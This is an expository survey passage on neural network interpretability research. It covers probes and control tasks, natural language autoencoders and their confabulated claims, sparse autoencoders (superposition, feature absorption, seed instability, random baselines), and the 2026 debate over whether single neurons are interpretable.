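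The first linear probes failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let p be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × p = 1 and white when m × p = −1. Even if the network has one direction for m and another for p, no weighted sum of the two gives the right colour for all four combinations. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. The nonlinear probes therefore decoded the board correctly, but part of what they found was their own conversion of "mine" and "yours" into black and white.

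The "mine" and "yours" coding suits the task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. With a black and white coding, the network would need two versions of the rule. The first results did not suggest the "mine" and "yours" coding, however. A failed linear probe shows only that the network does not linearly encode the property *as the researcher has defined it*, and the same structure can look simple or complicated depending on the definition. This matters for any search for symbols, because a network may well use categories that have no name in English or in linguistics.

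### Control tasks

The main objection to probes is that a probe may have learned the task itself from its training labels, or may have picked up information that the network contains but never uses.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to deal with the first part. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it occurred. Nothing about grammar helps with this task. A probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Their results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent, were:

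| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gained only 0.1 points on the real task, but it made the probe much better at memorising. Since most English words have one usual part of speech, a probe that had memorised a list of them would score well on the real task too, so this probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. In another task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, the usual way to limit memorisation in such probes, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random labels.

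Whether ELMo's first or second layer better represents parts of speech depends on the measure. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe with both part-of-speech tagging and the control task.

Selectivity therefore depends partly on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts the language model for the part of speech instead of attaching a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's criterion it would have been the least selective method in the comparison, but other tests had pointed the other way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can learn the control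 task's random labels. Those labels depend on the word, which the model's activations encode. This is a fair criticism of using control accuracy to measure how much the probe itself memorises, but it does not justify relying on a probe that does equally well on both tasks.

A control task also rules out only the shortcut it imitates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which goes too far if another shortcut is available. Researchers now design controls for the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it solve a task. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One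 control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes reported for the main layers still beat this control.

None of this addresses the second part of the objection, which a small version of Othello-GPT shows is justified. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer model plays legal moves about 95% of the time and that linear probes can find a board in its activations, but that its choice of moves does not causally depend on that board. A four-layer model did use the board, a difference that probes alone could not have revealed.

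### Decoders that answer in words

A probe can only find properties that a researcher has thought of and labelled. Other decoders turn activations into words. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer and lists the most likely tokens, and the Jacobian lens uses derivatives of the model's later computation for a similar purpose. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about activations placed in their prompts. However, an oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian might guess the answer from the question itself.

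Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that describes activations without needing a question about them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model. The activation verbalizer is prompted to describe a vector, with the activation h inserted in place of a word's embedding. The activation reconstructor receives only the resulting text and converts it back into a vector ĥ. Both are trained to minimize the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor is trained directly on this error, while the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to smaller errors.

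Nothing in this objective requires readable English, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training both modules on summaries of the text before each activation, written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained,

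FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation and E is an average over many activations. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Researchers have found things with this method that they were not looking for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts mentioned the foreign language well before the model switched to it and before any plausible cue in the message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

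The researchers also tested the NLA's texts by editing them and using the edits to change the model's activations. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When they added the difference with enough strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

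Individual statements were much less reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another language model compare the NLA's claims with the original text. Claims about the text's general theme were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA named a historical source that the passage did not mention. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend looking for repeated themes.

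Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. More than 75% of the NLAs' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA's output gave three other names. Yet a language model given only the NLA's text could pick the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic found that the rate stayed flat. Their count may overstate the errors somewhat, since a statement about what the model expects next could be true without support in the source text.

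### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false text

The reconstructor can produce the right vector from a false text. Suppose an activation encodes that a passage is about a cat but not the cat's name. If the verbalizer writes "a story about a cat called Tom" and the reconstructor ignores names, the invented name doesn't increase the reconstruction error. A false detail on the right topic can even reduce the error by moving the reconstruction closer to the original vector.

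In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) apply this to statements about what a state does. A text might correctly link an activation to words like "sorry" and also include the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The link alone may be enough to identify the activation, so the claim could be false without making the identification worse. This is especially serious because a reader can check claims about the source text but can't check claims about what the model is planning in the same way.

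Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score depends at least partly on whether claims are true. But the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the source text. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, in texts from a released NLA. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share of claims that affect reconstruction is probably higher, because the test was not very sensitive, but reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the gist.

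*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separately tests how well the reconstructor distinguishes texts about different conversations and texts that differ in one claim, because a single score can hide the difference between these abilities. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor got closer to an activation from its own text than from a text about another conversation. When the alternative was the same text with one claim falsified, the original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

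Conversely, a true and informative statement may earn no reward. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Saying that it is horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, just like the average of all four. If the reconstructor must output a single direction, its expected squared error is 2 with or without this statement. They therefore trained a version in which the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that fit a text. This limited the growth of unsupported claims.

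The verbalizer may also infer things that the activation does not encode. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested earlier decoders by rebuilding the input text from the activations and then answering questions from that text alone. This matched verbalization on half the tasks. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, however, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that Qwen3-8B usually identified an author's age or native language, or a book's period, more accurately from NLA texts than from the original text. This suggests that the NLA can draw out knowledge that the model does not readily express, although the verbalizer could have made some of the inferences itself.

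They also found that longer training made the texts less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. They cite *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tested whether a predictor could tell from a transcript if an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with access to an NLA than with the transcript alone.

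One remedy is to reward true claims and penalise false ones during training. Bazzani and Mossing did this in a short final phase, with a language model as the judge, and the accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially. When they applied the reward throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges. The judge could only assess claims that the source text confirms or contradicts, so the reward did not directly check statements about the model's own reasoning.

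## Decomposing activations into features without labels

Like natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders need no labels, but they break each activation vector into a sum of directions instead of describing it in words. The superposition hypothesis is the usual reason for expecting this to work.

### Superposition

A layer can represent only as many features as it has units if each feature's direction is at right angles to all the others. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than this by using directions that are not all at right angles.

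Suppose a layer of two units has to store three features. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The next layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. When only the first feature is active, the activation vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. An activation function that sets negative numbers to zero turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the original values of the three features.

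When the first two features are both active at full strength, the vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After clipping, the third feature is correctly absent, but the other two appear at half their real strength. If the second feature is only half as strong as the first, its reading is zero. If all three are equally strong, they cancel out and every reading is zero. The code therefore works only if the features are rarely active together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. That share rises to 57% if each is active on half of inputs.

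*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training produces such codes. Its small networks compressed a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and rebuilt it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two hidden units, a network stored only the two most important features if all five were usually active. When the features were rarely active, it stored more features by giving them overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never did this, because they had no way to remove the resulting interference.

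These experiments show that superposition can arise in training, but Elhage and colleagues knew the features because they had generated the data. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model. Superposition would explain why many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the example with three directions, the first unit takes part in all three features. Some researchers dispute that single units are so hard to interpret. Superposition would also mean that the features could still be read from the activations if someone found their directions.

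### How a sparse autoencoder works

The entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are its estimates of these directions. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used at Anthropic, the encoder, decoder and loss are

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e),

x̂ = W_d f + b_d,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i.

Here x is an activation vector from the network, and f lists how active each dictionary entry is. Each column of W_d is the direction of one entry. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry's activity and adds up the results. The vector b_d is a fixed baseline that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and b_e can keep entries inactive when their signals are weak. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalises total activity, and λ sets the balance between the two.

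The three directions from the example show why the penalty is necessary. They add up to zero, so the activities (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) produce the same vector and have the same reconstruction error. But the total activity is 1 for the first and 2.5 for the second, so the penalty is lower for the first, which is the correct answer. The columns of W_d must also have length one. Otherwise, training could double every direction and halve every activity, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

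The L1 penalty also lowers the activity of entries that should be active. Newer variants therefore limit the number of active entries in other ways. TopK autoencoders keep only the k most active entries for each vector, and BatchTopK autoencoders apply the limit to a whole batch of vectors, so some vectors can use more entries than others. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each entry. Matryoshka autoencoders train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

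A dictionary entry resembles a classical symbol in that it is either active or inactive and has the same direction in every sentence. But a sum of entries for single words does not specify which word is the subject and which is the object (the binding problem). Entries such as "cats-as-subject" do specify this, but they bring back the problems that Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

### From one layer to large language models

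Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 units in a one-layer transformer. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. In blinded ratings, the entries were much easier to interpret than the units.

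Bricken and colleagues first tried to train networks without superposition, in some cases allowing only one unit to be active at a time, but the units still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with a network that has one on/off unit and four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the unit responds only to A, the network predicts A's token correctly but otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the unit responds to both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic unit even without superposition.

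In 2024, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. The best-known result is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic manipulated to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in all its responses (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). Many later studies have used Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models.

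There are too many entries to inspect by hand, so researchers use language models to label them. One model reads texts that strongly activate an entry and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the entry, and the accuracy of its predictions serves as an interpretability score.

Some researchers hoped to list all of a network's features in this way and check whether any were dangerous. That would require the dictionary to contain the same features the network uses. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really made of features or features are just a convenient description. Later studies have produced much evidence on this question.

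### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, separate entries for algebra and geometry may replace a single entry for mathematics. This is called feature splitting. It makes the number of features depend partly on the size of the dictionary, but the narrower categories can still be useful. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious problem.

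A study of how dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B represent the first letters of words found an entry that seemed to stand for "starts with S" but did not respond to the word "short". Another entry, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead. When the researchers set that entry to zero, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell sharply. After they removed the part of the entry's direction that pointed the same way as a probe for S, deleting the rest had no significant effect. The entry for "short" had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

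The loss favors using a single entry for features that occur together. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions s and t, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and the activation vector for the word "short" is s + t. Representing it with a separate entry for each feature gives a total activity of 2. A single entry with direction (s + t)/√2 produces the same vector with an activity of √2 ≈ 1.41. In a TopK autoencoder, the combined entry takes up one of the k places instead of two.

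Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy setting with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another. Absorption also appeared in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing a dictionary's size or its number of active entries did not eliminate it.

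An inactive entry is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. For example, an entry that seems to track deception might miss one kind of deception because a more specific entry has absorbed it. Absorption also makes a network look less systematic than it is. The dictionary uses different entries for the S in "short" and the S in other words, but a linear probe can find the same S direction in both.

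### Dictionaries from different seeds

If a dictionary listed the features the network itself uses, retraining the dictionary from a different random starting point, or seed, should produce the same entries in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired entries from separately trained dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For a dictionary of about 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries were shared between two seeds. For a smaller dictionary trained on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. With nine seeds, about 35% of the entries in a Pythia dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these unmatched entries had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations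 of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses some features that a person would recognise.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 and compared only decoder directions. In their main setting, about 52% of entries recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. They called these entries stable and unstable. The proportions depended heavily on the type of autoencoder:

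| Type | Average active entries | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several limits on the number of active entries. The original L1 design is the most stable but gives the worst reconstructions. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

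The unstable entries matter less. Deleting them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than deleting a quarter as many stable entries. They also tend to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries from one run occupied much the same subspace as those from another. They suggest that the runs often find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. To test whether this could cause instability, they made artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 features in nearly every run, but entries for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that dividing the same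 region differently can cause instability, but not that it accounts for every unstable entry in GPT-2.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs within a single dictionary of which entries are stable. In three runs on Pythia 70M, about 64% of entries were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. The last figure is low partly because most entries in those dictionaries were almost never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. With 64 active entries, a ranking based on six simple statistics from one run placed a stable entry above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close an entry's direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours.

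Entries in crowded regions were more stable, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected crowding to give an autoencoder more freedom to choose different directions, as in the artificial plane. One possible reason for the difference is that the unstable entries in GPT-2 are much less confined, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, so they need not be crowded. In Pythia, matched pairs of crowded entries were usually active on the same tokens, so they were not just matching any nearby direction.

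In all three studies, every run used the same data in the same order, and different data would probably have reduced the overlap. Even high overlap does not prove that the entries are the network's own features, because the same error could occur in every run. Absorption is a likely example, since it lowers the loss whatever the seed.

### Curves divided among many entries

Networks also represent some things along curves, such as the days of the week, which lie around a circle, whereas each dictionary entry is a straight direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a dictionary can represent a curve. In capture, a small, fixed group of entries spans the space containing the curve, and their activities change smoothly from point to point. In shattering, each part of the curve has its own entries, such as one for Monday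 and one for Tuesday. In dilution, which is a mixture of the two, many overlapping entries are active at each point, and no small group covers the whole curve.

One study trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known curve, it added the most useful entries one at a time and measured how well they reconstructed the curve together. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the curve occupies, as dilution predicts. On the curve for years, some entries responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

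This gives defenders of sparse autoencoders an answer to some of the criticism. A curve can be divided in many equally good ways, so different seeds can produce different entries without either dictionary being wrong. The curvature could also explain why changing a single entry often controls a model poorly, since moving along one straight direction takes the activations off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues think the information is preserved but researchers are looking at pieces that are too small.

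It is then difficult to work out which entries belong together. In a comparison on colours, weekdays and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping entries that point in similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did, worked poorly, and that it worked better to look at which entries are active together. They used an Ising model, from physics, which gives each pair of entries a number that is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the effects of all the other entries. Two weekday entries that are never active together can therefore still end up in the same group. The method recovered known curves without labels and found a new one that tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still describe it as a workaround, because entries that respond to several things blur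 the groups.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that the interpretability scores were similar in many settings, especially with the larger models, even though scores should be low for a model that has learned nothing.

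A likely reason is that a random network still turns different tokens into different vectors, so an autoencoder can find an entry for a particular word, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each entry. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, the interpretability scores could still be high, but the share of stable entries fell sharply. An entry can therefore score well even if it reflects only the input text, but trained networks do contain structure that random ones lack.

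Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They first showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well with the wrong dictionary. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. All four found mainly the most common features.

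One study compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random versions on real activations, where nobody knows the correct features. In the most successful version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, the best partly random versions scored close to ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on identifying a concept from a single entry (0.69 against 0.72), and on changing one fact about a subject without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

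These results are weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than they may seem. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, so training can still change it substantially. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder directions, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the scores for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. But even this version could match an ordinary autoencoder at identifying concepts from single entries, because among more than 70,000 entries, some will fit a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

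### Known and unknown concepts

Dictionary entries can be tested on practical tasks without knowing the true features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if the entries represent meaningful concepts, they should make it easier to train a probe, especially when the training data are poor. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of ordinary probes and then from the same set with probes on dictionary entries added.

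With plenty of data from Gemma 2 9B, the dictionary probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the candidate methods slightly lowered average performance on new examples. They gave no consistent advantage when there were few examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, ordinary logistic regression also did better than the dictionary probes when some training labels were wrong and when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

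Peng and colleagues describe a second large evaluation, by Wu and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders were worse than simple methods at detecting 500 concepts in text. The autoencoders were also worse than prompting or further training at getting a model to include a concept in its answers. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

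Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks begin with a known concept. If a researcher can name the concept and collect examples of it, a probe can use the original activations, which contain at least as much information as the dictionary's reconstruction. A dictionary is more useful when the researcher is looking for unknown concepts, because it can produce a list of candidates, which a probe can't do. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, or which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

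This use requires less of the dictionary. If an entry suggests that surprise makes people click on headlines, the researcher can label new headlines for surprise and test the idea without the autoencoder, so it doesn't matter whether another seed would have produced the same entry. But the dictionary still has to find things that simpler methods would miss. Kantamneni and colleagues also used dictionary entries to look for mislabelled data and misleading patterns in their datasets. The entries revealed such problems, but simple methods without an autoencoder could give similar results.

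## Whether single neurons are enough

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single units seemed to mix too many meanings to interpret. In 2026, several groups re-examined single units and reported that many have a clear meaning. If they are right, the search for larger structures may be less necessary than it seemed.

The debate mostly concerns the hidden units of a transformer's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which is what "neurons" usually means in a transformer. Each layer has an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. If neuron i has activation a_i and output vector w_i, the MLP adds Σ a_i w_i to the vector at that position. A sparse autoencoder's decoder computes a similar sum, but the result only approximates the model's activations, whereas the neurons are part of the model.

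### Polysemantic units and superposition

The best-known polysemantic unit comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that the unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Single neurons looked even less promising in language models. In 2023, a team at OpenAI that included Cammarata had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL. According to *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* (2024), an essay on the Alignment Forum, the explanations captured over half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

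Superposition would explain these results, but the essay also describes units that are polysemantic without superposition. In the toy code, which represents "cats" as (2, 1) and "dogs" as (1, 2), both units respond to both animals, even though there are only as many features as units. If the activations are a₁ and a₂, then (2a₁ − a₂)/3 gives the strength of "cats" and (2a₂ − a₁)/3 gives the strength of "dogs", with no interference. Under superposition, weighted sums cannot recover every feature without interference.

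Another example is a network that multiplies two numbers using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The units that help compute (x + y)² respond both to a large x and to a large y. A researcher who varied x and y separately might conclude that these units have two unrelated jobs, although the problem has only two dimensions.

If a network's features are only misaligned with its units, a change of axes is enough to find them. This may be partly true of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that AlexNet's most important principal components gave more complete explanations than its most important neurons, and that people found them easier to understand. There are never more principal components than units, so these explanations did not need a larger dictionary. A unit can also look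 polysemantic because it responds to one thing that the researcher has not recognised.

### Small circuits of neurons

The MLP's activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. No such function acts on the individual numbers in the MLP's output vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used those output numbers, and they repeat the comparison using the neurons' activations instead.

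Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, a model should prefer "are" to "is", and in "The athlete that the managers like" it has to ignore the nearer noun. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, the researchers replaced the activations of all candidate components outside it with their averages and computed

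faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with all the candidate components averaged out. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 for ∅ and 4 for the circuit, its faithfulness is 0.75. A perfect circuit scores 1. The researchers also averaged out the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the same formula should give 0.

In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output numbers, but at first they were still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. The researchers had chosen the components by moving each activation in steps from its value for a singular subject to its value for a plural one, or the reverse, and adding up the estimated effects on m. They then tried RelP, which makes a single estimate using a linear approximation of the model. With RelP, the neuron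 circuits were about as small as the feature circuits, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests.

Arora and colleagues also examined questions that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons encoded intermediate steps such as the state, and changing those neurons changed the model's output.

This is good evidence that neurons are as useful as dictionary features for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task. It is weaker evidence that each neuron has a clear meaning, because a neuron that helps with agreement may do something different in other texts. Controlling a choice between singular and plural also takes about 200 neurons, so even this simple distinction involves a pattern over many units.

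### Recursive generalization

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

He reinterprets the cat-and-car unit as a detector of V shapes, which occur in both cat faces and car fronts. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that the unit also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. A person can find something in common between almost any two objects, so the explanation is more convincing because it also accounts for these other images. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), a later revision of the essay makes clear that the unit still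 detects cats and cars.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things too. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

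Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about small networks. If superposition makes a network pack unrelated features together when it runs out of units, smaller networks should have more neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks responded to broader categories instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. He judged 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of an improved version easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original, and attributed the difference to the architecture.

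The results for image models may not hold for language models, where Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

These numbers depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata's tool reported unrelated jobs for a neuron that detects the *Titanic*, but the tool used only the preceding text and did not detect that the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". He warns against taking any single score too seriously.

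### What the percentages measure

It is tempting to compare the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they are not like for like. The earlier team asked how well an explanation predicted a neuron's activations, while Cammarata asks whether those activations have one main theme. "Weather" might be the right theme for a neuron and still not predict which words about weather activate it. The models also differ. A later check of GPT-2 XL, which Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) describes, helps to separate these differences:

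| Model | Neurons assessed | Criterion | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2023) | About 307,000 | Explanation captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL (2026) | 500 chosen at random | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B (2026) | Preliminary audits | One main job for each pole | About 90% |

The first two rows use the same model, so most of the rise from 1.7% must come from the new criterion and better tools. Only the difference between 70% and 90% could come from a difference between the models.

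IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. This matters because someone who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would not predict that it responds to "do it yourself", even though each step in the chain between them makes sense.

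A stricter test is whether a description of a neuron predicts what the neuron does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them, then gave only the descriptions to a judge model. The judge distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This task is fairly easy, because even a vague description of a specialised neuron would rule out most random passages.

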